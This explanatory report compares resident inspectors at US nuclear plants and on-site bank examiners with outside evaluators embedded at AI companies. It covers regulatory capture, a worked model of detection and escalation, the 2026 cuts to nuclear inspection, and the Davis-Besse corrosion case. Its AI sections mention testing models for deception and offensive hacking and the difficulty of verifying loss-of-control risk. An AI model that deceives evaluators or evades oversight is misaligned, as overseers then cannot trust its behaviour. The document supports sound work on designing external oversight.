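# Resident inspectors at nuclear plants, on-site examiners at large banks, and embedded evaluators at AI companies

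## Why a regulator would station staff inside a firm

Most regulators work from their own offices, reading what firms send them and occasionally sending someone to inspect. A few keep staff at the firm year-round, for years at a time. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and federal bank regulators do it at the largest banks. In the autumn of 2026, two developers of artificial intelligence (AI), Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms partly borrowed from these older arrangements.

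A resident inspector is an NRC employee whose permanent workplace is one nuclear plant. An on-site examiner is a bank regulator's employee who works for long periods in the offices of one large bank. Both work for government agencies that can punish a firm. An embedded evaluator comes from a private outside organisation and works inside an AI company, with internal access, to assess its models and safety practices. The evaluator's rights inside the company come from an agreement that the company chose to sign.

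### What a visitor misses

The case for stationing staff inside a firm starts from the fact that the firm knows more about itself than its regulator does. A power plant's staff know which pump keeps failing, and a bank's traders know which limits nobody enforces, but a regulator learns such things only if the firm reports them or an inspector happens upon them. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines the term to mean that regulators depend on firms for specialised knowledge and financial data, and may also be unable to view what they receive with any scepticism.

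Until the NRC began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s, they travelled there from five regional offices. According to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), written during the changeover, they spent about a quarter of their time on site and most of the rest at their desks, preparing inspections, evaluating the results and writing them up. With so little time at the plant, they relied on its paperwork, so the system placed "considerable confidence" in the owner's competence and in the accuracy of his documents. Records cover the whole history of the plant, which observation cannot, but the owner's staff write them. An inspector can learn from a log that a crew tested a valve on Tuesday, but has to watch the test to know whether the crew followed the procedure.

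Plants could also prepare for inspectors' visits. NRC policy called for unannounced inspections where possible, but supervisors could warn the owner in advance to make sure the right people and records would be available. Officials told the GAO that the warning made little difference, since utility managers could generally predict the date anyway. Getting through the gate could take as much as 30 minutes, which gave managers more time to prepare. A resident inspector is already on site and can enter the control room unescorted, so managers don't get that time.

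Stationing inspectors on site also gives them time to become familiar with the plant. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) estimated that a resident needs one to two years to get to know a plant fully. If someone who works there every day needs that long, an inspector who divides a quarter of the working year among several plants may never know any of them fully.

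Visits still had value, because regional inspectors were specialists who saw many reactors and could compare them, whereas a resident sees one. The NRC's 1977 study, which persuaded its commissioners to adopt residents, rated the visiting system as effective but in need of improvement, though the GAO thought the study's criteria very subjective. Residents also see only a sample of the work, since they normally work the main day shift. The GAO judged that round-the-clock cover, which would take five or six inspectors per plant, was not worthwhile unless their duties grew a great deal. Being based at a plant also doesn't guarantee that an inspector watches the work, and the GAO found that the NRC had loaded its early residents with routine checks of records. The GAO concluded that residents should complement visiting inspectors, not replace them, but admitted that its evidence was only subjective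 because the NRC had no way of measuring whether either kind of inspection worked.

AI companies present a version of the same problem. Outside testing of their models began as checks timed to product launches. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release, and for GPT-5 the tests covered deception and offensive hacking, among other things. Such tests examine a model at one moment and reveal much less about how the company trained it or what staff were already doing with it internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that calls for rigorous third-party checks of developers' safety claims, argues that publishing more information would not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned that without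 deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about the risk of losing control of AI systems. Deeper access would help Apollo's own work, but nuclear inspectors in the 1970s had much the same difficulty with plant owners' documents.

### The regulators and the evaluators

The NRC licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. It launched its resident programme in 1978, a year before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC says it now has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at every plant. No resident may stay at one plant for more than seven years. Requiring inspectors or examiners to move to another site after a fixed time is called rotation.

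The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is a bureau of the US Treasury that charters and supervises national banks. It can examine a bank at will and take enforcement action against unsafe practices. The GAO reported that in 2018 the OCC oversaw more than 1,300 institutions with about $12 trillion in assets, and that about 720 of its examiners worked in the unit responsible for the largest and most complex banks. Under continuous supervision, each of the largest banks has an assigned team that examines it all year round, while smaller banks get periodic visits. Every five years, the OCC moves the lead examiner of each large bank to a different large bank.

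The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks, so one banking group can have OCC examiners at its national bank and Federal Reserve examiners at the parent company. A Board of Governors in Washington sets policy, and twelve regional Reserve Banks supply most of the examiners. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) covers several of the biggest firms because they are headquartered in its district. The Federal Reserve supervises the largest groups through a dedicated programme, and GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) treats capture by the industry as one of the risks the Board has to manage there. Many of these groups are systemically important, meaning so large and connected that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system.

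The organisations that evaluate AI are younger and have no public authority. METR, a US nonprofit, split off from a research group, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023. Its list of publications shows that it tests advanced models before release and reviews the risk reports that companies write about themselves. SecureBio, another nonprofit, specialises in biological risk, and Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The proposal to embed evaluators in AI companies became prominent when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for more time for safety work to catch up with AI capabilities. Under his plan, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises, every leading developer would give a team of evaluators ongoing access to its offices, tools, documents and staff, comparable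 to what its own employees have. The evaluators would report incidents, check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and verify "at the level of nuts and bolts" that it follows the practices it claims to.

Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that by mid-October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware and office space at Anthropic. Anthropic says it cannot veto their conclusions but can require narrowly defined redactions to a report before publication. The company likened the arrangement to bank oversight, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

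### The price of being close

Working inside a firm can change how a regulator's staff judge it. Definitions of regulatory capture vary, but the GAO defines it as a condition in which a regulator serves private interests, such as those of the industry it oversees, at the expense of the public interest, because of something the interested parties have done. Cultural capture needs no bribe or job offer. The GAO says it occurs when employees of the regulator and the firm come to share cultural values, which may make supervision less objective. GAO's *Big bank regulators at risk of influence?* (2019), a guide for general readers, traces these shared values to common education or experience. It also lists other causes of capture, such as frequent movement of staff between regulator and industry and an agency's dependence on fees from the banks it supervises. AI evaluators face a problem similar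 to fee dependence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them.

The main danger for a resident is probably the relationship with the plant's staff. Some studies the GAO reviewed indicate that regulators come to value relationships built through repeated contact, and may avoid decisions that would harm those relationships. In a 1979 report on nuclear inspectors, the GAO had already described how this might happen. The resident gets to know most of the plant's employees by first name and starts to feel part of the organisation. When outsiders raise questions about the plant, the resident defends it, because the questions now sound like criticism of the resident's own work. The GAO was making a prediction about a new programme, with little experience to go on. The NRC still took the risk seriously, and in a 1980 evaluation it called having a second inspector the best way to reduce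 it.

Information asymmetry is a reason to station staff inside a firm, but the GAO also lists it as a cause of regulatory capture. An examiner who spends years in a bank but learns about it only from its managers' briefings is closer to the firm but still relies on its version of events.

### Detect, escalate, act

Stationing staff inside a firm reduces harm only if someone detects the problem and escalates it, and the firm is then made to act. Escalating means passing the problem up to people who can compel the firm to act, or moving to a stronger measure. The NRC's procedure follows these steps. A resident inspector who identifies a significant safety issue raises it with the plant's operators and informs NRC management, and the agency then considers enforcement. Along the way the problem may become a finding, a formal record that the firm has to answer.

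Staying on site should help residents detect problems, for the reasons the GAO gave in 1979. Its effect on escalation is less certain, and may well be negative if residents grow reluctant to make trouble for people they see every day. To see how the two effects trade off, suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has 1,000 problems and has to fix 80% of those that reach the regulator's senior staff.

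| Invented numbers, out of 1,000 problems | Visitor | Resident | Resident who escalates less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector detects | 300 (30%) | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Inspector escalates | 270 (90% of those) | 360 (60% of those) | 270 (45% of those) |
| Firm fixes | 216 (80% of those) | 288 (80% of those) | 216 (80% of those) |

The resident gets 28.8% of the problems fixed and the visitor 21.6%, even though the resident escalates only 60% of the problems she finds. The share fixed is the product of the three rates, and the last rate is the same for both inspectors, so only the first two affect the comparison. The resident does better as long as 0.60 times her escalation rate exceeds 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.27. Because she finds twice as many problems as the visitor, she only has to escalate more than 45% of them, half the visitor's rate. Below 45%, the regulator would do better with a visitor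 who knows less but reports nearly everything.

The action rate matters when it differs between the resident and the visitor. If the firm must answer the visitor but can dismiss the resident's findings, she loses her advantage once it acts on only 60% of what she escalates, since 0.36 × 0.60 is again 0.216. Embedded evaluators have the most reason to worry about this step, because they cannot legally compel a repair and depend largely on what they can publish and on the company's willingness to listen.

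The same arithmetic explains the GAO's preference for using both kinds of inspector. If the visitor and the resident worked independently, at least one of them would escalate about 53% of the problems, and the firm would fix about 43%. In practice their findings overlap, since both tend to notice the obvious problems. If the visitor escalated only problems that the resident had also escalated, the share fixed would stay at 28.8%. The visitor adds value by catching problems the resident has missed or stopped mentioning.

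The GAO held in 1983 that rotating inspectors periodically makes them more objective, which here means a higher escalation rate. But an inspector who needs one to two years to learn a plant is not fully effective for 20% to 40% of a five-year posting, and that lowers detection. Whether rotation is worthwhile depends on the actual detection and escalation rates, which researchers have since tried to measure.

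The sketch counts all problems as equal, though one corroded reactor vessel can matter more than hundreds of late forms. It also ignores repairs that a firm makes because a resident mentioned a problem informally. If the firm in the example fixed a quarter of the 240 problems that the resident found but did not escalate, her total would rise from 288 to 348. So when an inspector reports little to her superiors, she may have become too lenient, or the firm may have already fixed the problems she raised.

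Each of the cases that follow raises the question of which step failed. Nobody may have seen the problem, an inspector may have seen it and not reported it to her superiors, or senior officials may have known and taken no action against the firm. The remedy depends on which of these happened, since more staff on site will not help an agency whose managers do not act on what the staff already report.

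Inspection results are often hard to interpret from outside. In 1979 several NRC officials remarked that resident inspectors were citing plant owners for fewer violations than expected. One inspector had reported 14 in twelve months and another only 2. One official suspected that the residents were losing their objectivity. Another thought they might be passing violations to the regional inspectors to record, in which case nothing was wrong. The new head of the inspection office said he was not sure what a low number would mean. The GAO could not tell either, because the NRC had never specified what it expected its inspections to produce.

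## The resident inspectors of US nuclear plants

### How the programme began

In early 1974, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed basing inspectors near reactors. A trial ran from mid-1974 to late 1976. According to the GAO, two inspectors moved so that they could cover four reactor sites between them. The *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980), by an NRC official and two consultants, gives the results. The inspectors spent more time on site and learned more about the plants, and the agency understood the plants' problems better. The evaluators saw no clear evidence that the inspectors had lost their objectivity, though a trial this small could hardly have settled the matter.

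The NRC then compared four ways of going further: continuing to base inspectors near clusters of plants, putting at least one full-time inspector at every site, inspecting operating plants around the clock, or combining full-time inspectors at every site with 24-hour monitoring of the control rooms. It chose one full-time inspector per site, which would more than double inspectors' time on site and cost about 30% more than the old system. Round-the-clock inspection would have cost much more, and the agency didn't expect it to make inspectors proportionately more useful. The NRC acknowledged that its choice carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because one person would usually deal alone with the same company every day. President Jimmy Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, and the commissioners approved the plan in June.

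A House committee was concerned about the inspectors' objectivity, writing that some loss of it was a "natural outgrowth" of frequent contact and no reflection on any inspector's character. It also doubted that one person could know enough engineering to oversee the construction and operation of a whole plant. On the second point, the NRC replied that specialists from its regional offices would keep visiting.

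The money came through in July 1978, and the NRC planned to have 22 resident inspectors in place by the end of September, but only eight had arrived by then. By the end of December there were 18, of whom 11 worked at operating reactors and the others at construction sites and fuel plants. The GAO's count of 20 sites for the first round probably refers to assignments rather than to inspectors who had moved.

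The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 expanded the programme but also delayed it. The NRC sent staff to deal with the accident, which is one reason it had only 40 residents in place that September, short of its goal of 49. In July the commissioners approved a minimum of two residents at most sites. A site with one or two reactors would have a senior resident and one colleague, and a site with three reactors a senior resident and two colleagues. Three Mile Island would get seven residents. The target for September 1980 rose from about 75 residents to 157.

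According to NRC's *Task I.B.2*, an entry in its follow-up to the accident, staffing reached 94% of the target by December 1980. The agency thought this was about as high as it could go, because people kept leaving and replacements took time to arrive. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, dates coverage of every operating site to 1981. Most senior residents came from the experienced inspectors in the regional offices, and Greher and colleagues reported concern that expanding this fast would weaken those offices for a while. Specialists in the regional offices were supposed to make up for what a resident did not know.

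### The right to walk in

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant's owner to give the NRC rent-free office space on site. The owner must also give residents the same immediate access as regular employees once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation protection rules. Staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived or is present unless the inspector asks them to.

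The office space costs some owners very little. One was already extending its administration building when the programme began and added a room. Another bought a trailer for $42,000. The NRC pays for the furniture, telephones and clerical help.

Plant staff usually accompanied regional inspectors and fetched documents for them. Residents have access without an escort, so they find documents themselves and can put questions directly to the people who know the answers. This saves the company work, which is one reason owners came to like the programme. It also means managers no longer choose what the inspector sees or who is in the room when an employee answers.

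Owners had been less keen beforehand. Consultants interviewed 62 employees of six utilities for the 1980 report, and most found having a resident no more rewarding in itself than having a policeman in the living room. Those with little experience of residents worried that an inspector would make staff nervous or intrude on meetings where people were thinking aloud, but those who had worked with one longer were less concerned.

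### A day at the plant

A resident's day usually starts in the control room. The resident reads the operators' log entries since the last visit, looks at the instruments and asks about anything unusual. This is partly to check that the reactor is within its technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to its licence, which include, for example, which safety equipment has to be working while the reactor runs.

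Plant managers meet each morning to plan the day's work, and residents can sit in to learn which equipment will be out of service and which jobs will overlap. Taking one pump out for maintenance may be safe, but less so if electricians are working on the power supply to its backup the same day. The NRC also has residents routinely check the plant's corrective action records, where employees report faults and managers record the repairs. The resident reads the new entries, judges whether plant staff have understood each problem, and picks a few to look at in person.

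Then the resident walks through the plant. After the accident, the NRC listed problems inspectors should look for, including valves and switches in the wrong position, the wrong lubricant in a machine, badly tightened valve packing, and unauthorised jumpers, which are temporary wires that bypass part of a circuit. When the plant tests a safety system, a resident may follow the whole test, checking that the instruments are calibrated, watching the crew follow the procedure, and confirming afterwards that the equipment is back in service. Equipment that passed its test won't work if nobody reconnected it, and a paper record may not show that.

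Residents also talk to employees, who can bring them safety allegations. In the early years they spoke by phone with their supervisors at the regional office almost every working day. Residents write up their inspections in reports that the NRC publishes every quarter.

Some inspections happen at night or on weekends. Because residents live near the plant and can enter it as an employee would, they can make surprise visits outside the day shift more easily than someone who has to travel. They are also close by when something goes wrong. In one early case, a reactor shut down late at night and the owner telephoned the resident at home. He went back to the plant and told headquarters that there was no serious problem and that the owner had acted properly. In another, a truck spilled some material that might have been radioactive, and a resident surveyed the area and told the local authorities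 that it was not contaminated.

The early figures on working time show how much of a resident's day went on other things.

| Share of working time (%) | Regional inspectors | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | 21.4 | 48.8 |
| Following up events and problems | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Writing up inspections and enforcement | 25.5 | 16.0 |
| Support for managers and other NRC offices | 12.5 | 19.2 |
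| Travel | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Other | 22.6 | 7.6 |

Greher and colleagues report that from October 1978 to June 1979, residents spent about 95% of their working time on site but only 53% of it inspecting. Regional inspectors spent 29% of their working time inspecting. Some residents lost more than 15% of their time to collecting the mail, because the NRC sent it to the nearest post office, often 15 to 25 miles away. Inspection time is only a rough guide to how many problems an inspector will find. Residents complained that the standard checklists kept them from probing areas they already knew to be weak, so they may have spent some of the additional hours on the wrong areas.

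Visiting specialists inspect welding, radiation protection, physical security, emergency planning and the engineering of safety systems, which require expertise few residents have. In security, for instance, the resident watches guards and equipment from day to day, while a regional inspector examines a sample of access controls, training and fitness-for-duty tests in depth. Even with both kinds of inspector, the NRC checks only a sample of what happens at a plant. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the residents missed corrosion that was discovered in 2002.

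### From a fault to a coloured finding

Since April 2000 the NRC has judged plants under the Reactor Oversight Process. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC staff paper for the agency's commissioners, says people regarded the previous system as inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. The new system was supposed to base the response to a problem on how much risk the problem created. Every plant receives the same minimum set of inspections, known as the baseline, and the NRC adds more if the results are bad.

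In a hypothetical case, a resident walking through the plant sees that a valve supplying a backup cooling pump is shut when it should be open. She tells the shift manager, whose crew opens it and reports the fault in the plant's own records. The plant is safe again, but the resident still wants to know how long the valve was shut, why nobody noticed, and whether the pump would have worked in an emergency. If the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard, she has to decide whether the lapse is "more than minor", which would make it a finding. The plant must still correct a minor lapse, but the NRC generally doesn't document it.

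The NRC then estimates the finding's significance and gives it a colour. For many reactor faults, it uses the increase in the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, which the agency considers very low. White runs from one in a million to one in 100,000, yellow from there to one in 10,000, and red is anything above that. Suppose that losing the pump for a full year would raise the probability of core damage by 20 in a million. If the valve was shut for two weeks, the increase is 20 × 14/365, or about 0.8 in a million, and the finding is green. If it was shut for three weeks, the increase is about 1.2 in a million and the finding is white. The finding changes from green to white at a little over 18 days.

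For a green finding, the plant corrects the problem through its normal process and the NRC describes the finding in a public report. The NRC reviews white, yellow and red findings at a higher level and follows them with further inspection. These findings also normally count in the Action Matrix, the table the NRC uses to decide how closely to oversee a plant.

Under this calculation, a resident who spots the valve in the first two weeks turns what would have been a white finding into a green one. This makes it hard to judge residents by their findings, because the number of serious findings can fall when inspection is good, when the plant runs well, or when an inspector has stopped looking.

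The number of green findings is even harder to interpret. NRC staff separate the findings that inspectors identify from "self-revealed" ones, where a failure makes the problem obvious. Self-revealed green findings fell by between 25% and 50% over about 20 years, depending on the years compared. Those that inspectors identified fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again to 2024. The pandemic explains some of this, since it disrupted inspections in 2020, but the staff say the number also depends on how inspectors interpret "more than minor". The number recorded varied widely among the NRC's regions, most of all in 2013. In 2015 the agency trained inspectors to apply the threshold in the same way, and the number of findings dropped, though the training would not have made the plants much safer. In 1979 the GAO could not tell what a resident's low violation count meant, and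 much the same uncertainty remains.

### Keeping residents independent

From the start, the NRC took precautions to keep resident inspectors from becoming too close to the plant. It chose people it considered mature and independent, and it did not send anyone to a plant whose owner had recently employed them. Before they moved, it warned them in training about losing their objectivity. Residents could not join the company's social events, share a car with its employees or ride the plant's bus. These restrictions also applied to their families, which was hard in small towns where the plant might be the main employer. The NRC still discourages residents from social activities with plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. Federal ethics rules also bar inspectors from owning shares in the companies that run nuclear plants.

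The rules make the job lonelier and, by keeping inspectors distant from plant employees, may also reduce what the NRC learns. Many of the utility employees interviewed for the 1980 report said they would volunteer more than a question required if they found the inspector personable and interested in the big safety issues. The NRC tries to keep conversations at work friendly without letting them become friendships, though that must be difficult after several years.

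The NRC limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. In 1980 it intended postings to last three to five years, and the limit is now seven. If it takes one to two years to learn a plant, as the GAO estimated, a resident spends 20% to 40% of a five-year posting learning it, compared with 14% to 29% of a seven-year posting. A longer posting gives the resident more time to use that knowledge, but also more time to grow familiar with the plant's staff.

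A second resident gives the first someone to talk to who doesn't work for the company. Greher and colleagues pointed out that the junior resident was not a true peer, and that many new recruits came from utilities or the Navy and had no experience at the NRC. New residents today also include engineers straight from college. To qualify, they must pass an examination by a board of at least three members, who test how they would apply their knowledge to situations at a plant. They take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years.

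Supervisors were another check, but a weaker one than the NRC had planned. They listened on the telephone for phrases such as "my licensee", which might suggest that a resident had begun to identify with the company. The residents had added to the supervisors' workload, which made visits more difficult, so the telephone became the main contact. The NRC also had special teams, reporting to headquarters, whose job included assessing whether inspectors were objective, but by 1980 they had not tried to do this directly. GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985) found that the NRC had since cut back the teams' inspections because INPO, which the nuclear industry set up and pays for, was doing similar evaluations. The NRC had thus given up part of a check on its inspectors' independence and relied on the industry to fill the gap.

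### Finding people for the job

Many reactors are in remote places, and a resident has to move there for a few years and then move again. The first residents lost an average of $5,000 on buying and selling houses, and one lost $14,000. Some couldn't find suitable housing or schools near the plant and lived further from work than before. Others were reluctant to apply for promotion because it would mean another move. The NRC now pays residents on a special salary scale and offers bonuses for relocating and for staying, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*.

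In a survey by the NRC's inspector general, which Lochbaum summarised in 2014, residents were fairly satisfied with the job itself. It found that 88% felt they had good continuity and that the agency did not take them away from their sites too much. They were less happy with the support they received. Only 52% said they got timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions, and 20% couldn't easily find the right person at headquarters to ask. Their office assistants could work only ten hours a week. Lochbaum, who had taught at the NRC's training centre, described a recent graduate who did well in courses on one type of reactor and was then sent to a plant with the other type.

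The whole agency has since shrunk. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, reports that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A 2024 law had given the agency new powers to hire people directly and pay them more flexibly. Two years later it had used neither, and had awarded only $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. These figures cover all kinds of staff, but the losses probably affect residents too, because senior residents have mainly come from experienced inspectors, who are the first to leave when a workforce retires.

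### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The same law, the ADVANCE Act, was meant to speed up the building of new reactors. It also required the NRC to tell Congress how it could improve its inspections. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise its oversight process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. The NRC made its first change that July. Its procedures set a range for how many checks of each kind inspectors should carry out. Inspectors had normally aimed for the middle of the range, but they would now do the minimum.

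NRC staff proposed larger cuts in February 2026, and the commissioners approved them on 25 March. Baseline inspection had been 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, only slightly below the 2,165 hours of 2000. Together with the changes of 2025 and others proposed for security, the new cuts reduce it by an estimated 38%, to about 1,250 hours.

Every existing plant keeps at least two resident inspectors because, according to the NRC's staff, daily observation is valuable. The staff's promise to keep them covers only today's large reactors. The NRC is still deciding whether it needs residents for the advanced designs that companies hope to build.

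Residents will do 232 fewer hours of routine work a year. The NRC is ending several of their separate procedures, including those for flood protection and maintenance, and moving the important parts into others. Residents will also do fewer fire checks, 12 to 20 instead of 16 to 24. They will spend 40 to 80 of the saved hours on engineering inspections and about 60 on other work that visiting inspectors used to do, such as emergency planning and security. That leaves roughly 90 to 130 hours for extra inspections when a plant has problems and for covering vacancies elsewhere.

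Visiting inspectors lose more hours than residents do, about 530 of the 765 cut from a typical site if the 232 hours and the 38% are measured from the same starting point. Engineering inspections fall from an average of 280 hours a year to 175, and their teams shrink from three or six people to an average of two and a half, which may include the resident. NRC staff expect the changes to reduce the number of inspectors at the regional offices. According to a CNN story carried by the broadcaster KQ2, an internal document proposed cuts of 56% for emergency preparedness, 48% for security, 38% for radiation protection and 30% for reactor safety. Some inspections will be done remotely when interviews and documents are enough, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

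The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer. Its staff count about 60% fewer events a year that could have led to a serious accident than in 2000. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have happened at about half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. There have been about 70% fewer white, yellow and red findings a year on average since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014, though part of that fall came from a change in how the NRC scores security findings. Inspections in several areas were finding very little. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size" oversight and let the agency and the industry concentrate on what matters most (NRC, 2026). One NRC commissioner welcomed the flexibility for residents, who know best where their own plants are weak.

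Some NRC staff disagree. One employee told CNN that the cuts could lead to fewer inspectors on the job. At least one staff member formally objected to the new threshold for findings, but the NRC has kept the objection confidential. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the agency was planning to cut safety and security inspections while creating an office to license advanced reactors.

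The safety figures show real improvements, and it's reasonable for inspection to change in response. But the figures describe plants that received about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so they can't show how the same plants would do with 1,250. The NRC also can't rely on findings to reveal a decline, because inspectors will be looking less often and the new threshold for "more than minor" will mean fewer green findings even where a plant's performance hasn't changed. In January the commissioners decided, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), that white findings a plant identifies itself will no longer count in the Action Matrix, though inspectors will still follow them up. That may encourage plants to look for their own faults, which would be a benefit, but it also makes the matrix a less complete record of what has gone wrong.

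Losing visiting inspectors' hours may matter more than losing residents' hours. Visiting inspectors were supposed to notice what residents miss, but residents are taking over some of their work, and the visitors who remain will come in smaller teams.

Nobody will be able to check the results for some time. The commissioners had earlier told staff to review the engineering inspections after their first four-year cycle, which would have ended in January 2027. The staff asked them to drop that review and wait until the new inspections had been running for 24 months. The NRC had also suspended some of its self-assessments of the oversight process for 2024 and 2025. The staff acknowledged that they could not work out exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

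## Davis-Besse, 2002: damage the resident inspectors missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, on Lake Erie in Ohio, discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years the damage grew. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the damage was the most serious safety issue in the US nuclear power industry since Three Mile Island.

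The NRC set up a task force to find out why its oversight had not prevented the damage. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* came out in September 2002. None of the task force's nine members came from the regional office responsible for the plant, according to the list in Howell, Hackett and colleagues' *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*. They were still NRC staff judging their own agency, but the agency's inspector general and the GAO also investigated.

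### How acid ate through the lid

The water that cools the reactor contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and so helps control the nuclear reaction. The water is under about 2,150 pounds per square inch of pressure, and the lid that holds it in is carbon steel, 18 feet across and 6.63 inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes pass through the lid, most of them for control rods. The tubes are made of a nickel alloy that resists corrosion but can crack, and one had cracked all the way through. Leaking coolant usually boils off and leaves dry crystals that do steel little harm. Where some of it stays wet, the acid becomes concentrated and can corrode steel quickly.

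The plant had shut down to refuel and to check the tubes for cracks. On 5 March a crew was repairing a cracked tube when it tipped sideways, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. Workers then found a cavity in the steel lid about the size of a pineapple, with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. It went through the full thickness of the steel, down to a stainless steel liner three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The liner was designed only to protect the lid from corrosion, but at the cavity it alone had been holding the reactor's pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

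If the liner had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. If the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months, though it warned that it knew little about how fast the corrosion and cracks were growing. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost its owner, FirstEnergy, about $640 million.

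A resident walking round the plant could not have seen the cavity and would have had to infer the damage from indirect signs. Insulation covered the lid, which sat inside a steel structure with 18 small openings. Engineers inspected the lid by pushing a camera through the openings, and one reported in 1996 that they could inspect only 50% to 60% of it. The company had proposed larger openings in 1990, cancelled them in 1992, revived the proposal in 1994 and postponed it at least 11 times.

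### The signs, 1992 to 2002

The team the NRC sent to the plant after the discovery concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The signs in the table below start earlier because a different leak had already shown what escaping acid did at this plant. The coolers listed are large units that cool the air around the reactor.

| Date | Sign | Did the resident inspectors know? |
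|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | Acid from a leaking pipe joint coats the air coolers. The company waits a year to repair the joint and finds that over an inch of steel has gone. | Yes, they saw both. |
| 1996 | A video shows acid on the lid, rust-coloured in places. | They could have. The company's report was in the plant's records. |
| Spring 1998 | A video shows more acid, much of it red-brown. | They could have, from the plant's records. |
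| Autumn 1998 | The company finds that acid has badly corroded three nuts on a valve, dissolving one completely. | Yes. The senior resident inspected the case in 1999. |
| November 1998 to May 2001 | Crews clean acid off the air coolers 28 times. | Yes, and their supervisor knew. |
| Late 1998 to February 2002 | Acid clogs the filters of the radiation monitors that help to detect leaks, which stop working hundreds of times. | Yes, and their supervisor knew. |
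| From May 1999 | The filters collect reddish-brown dust, which a laboratory identifies as rust, probably from a very small steam leak. | Yes. They described the rust in inspection reports. |
| Mid-1999 to February 2002 | The reactor loses 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of water a minute to unexplained leaks, up from about 0.06. | Yes. |
| April 2000 | Photographs show rust-coloured acid that has run out through the openings around the lid. | One resident probably saw them. |
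| April 2000 | Crews clean the lid but leave acid near its centre. | They were not told. Company records showed the job as done. |

FirstEnergy had explanations for most of this. Until May 1999 it mainly blamed a relief valve that was leaking steam, along with the flanges (bolted joints) above the lid, which had leaked for years. Both explanations were weak. The steam contained much less acid than the rest of the reactor's water, and the coolers and filters kept clogging after the company fixed the valve. Workers who inspected the flanges in 1999 found none leaking. The NRC task force thought that inspectors could have uncovered these weaknesses by questioning the company harder. Instead, in November 1999, the NRC agreed to relax a rule that could force the plant to shut down when its monitors clogged.

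The residents' best opportunity came during the refuelling shutdown of April 2000. A FirstEnergy official told the GAO that he had shown one of the two residents a report with the photographs. The resident did not remember this but had no reason to doubt the official. He said the pictures would not have worried him, because he did not know what rust and acid might mean and assumed that the company would deal with the lid before restarting. The other resident said he had quite possibly read the report and come to the same conclusion.

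The senior resident told the task force that he had known about acid on the lid but had not followed up or told his supervisor. He remembered white crystals and nothing to suggest a large amount. He wasn't certain which of two company reports he had read. One described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits, about an inch and a half thick in one place. The other mentioned only an accumulation and attributed it to the flanges.

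### Why nobody followed the signs up

The NRC was short of staff when Davis-Besse most needed attention. At the regional office in Illinois, the post of senior project engineer for the plant was vacant for most of the year from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, including during the 1998 and 2000 refuelling shutdowns. As a result, the plant received fewer inspection hours than normal. The region also had vacancies for residents and visiting inspectors, and its managers were busy with plants in worse standing. In April 2000 the residents were also learning the new Reactor Oversight Process, which took effect during the shutdown.

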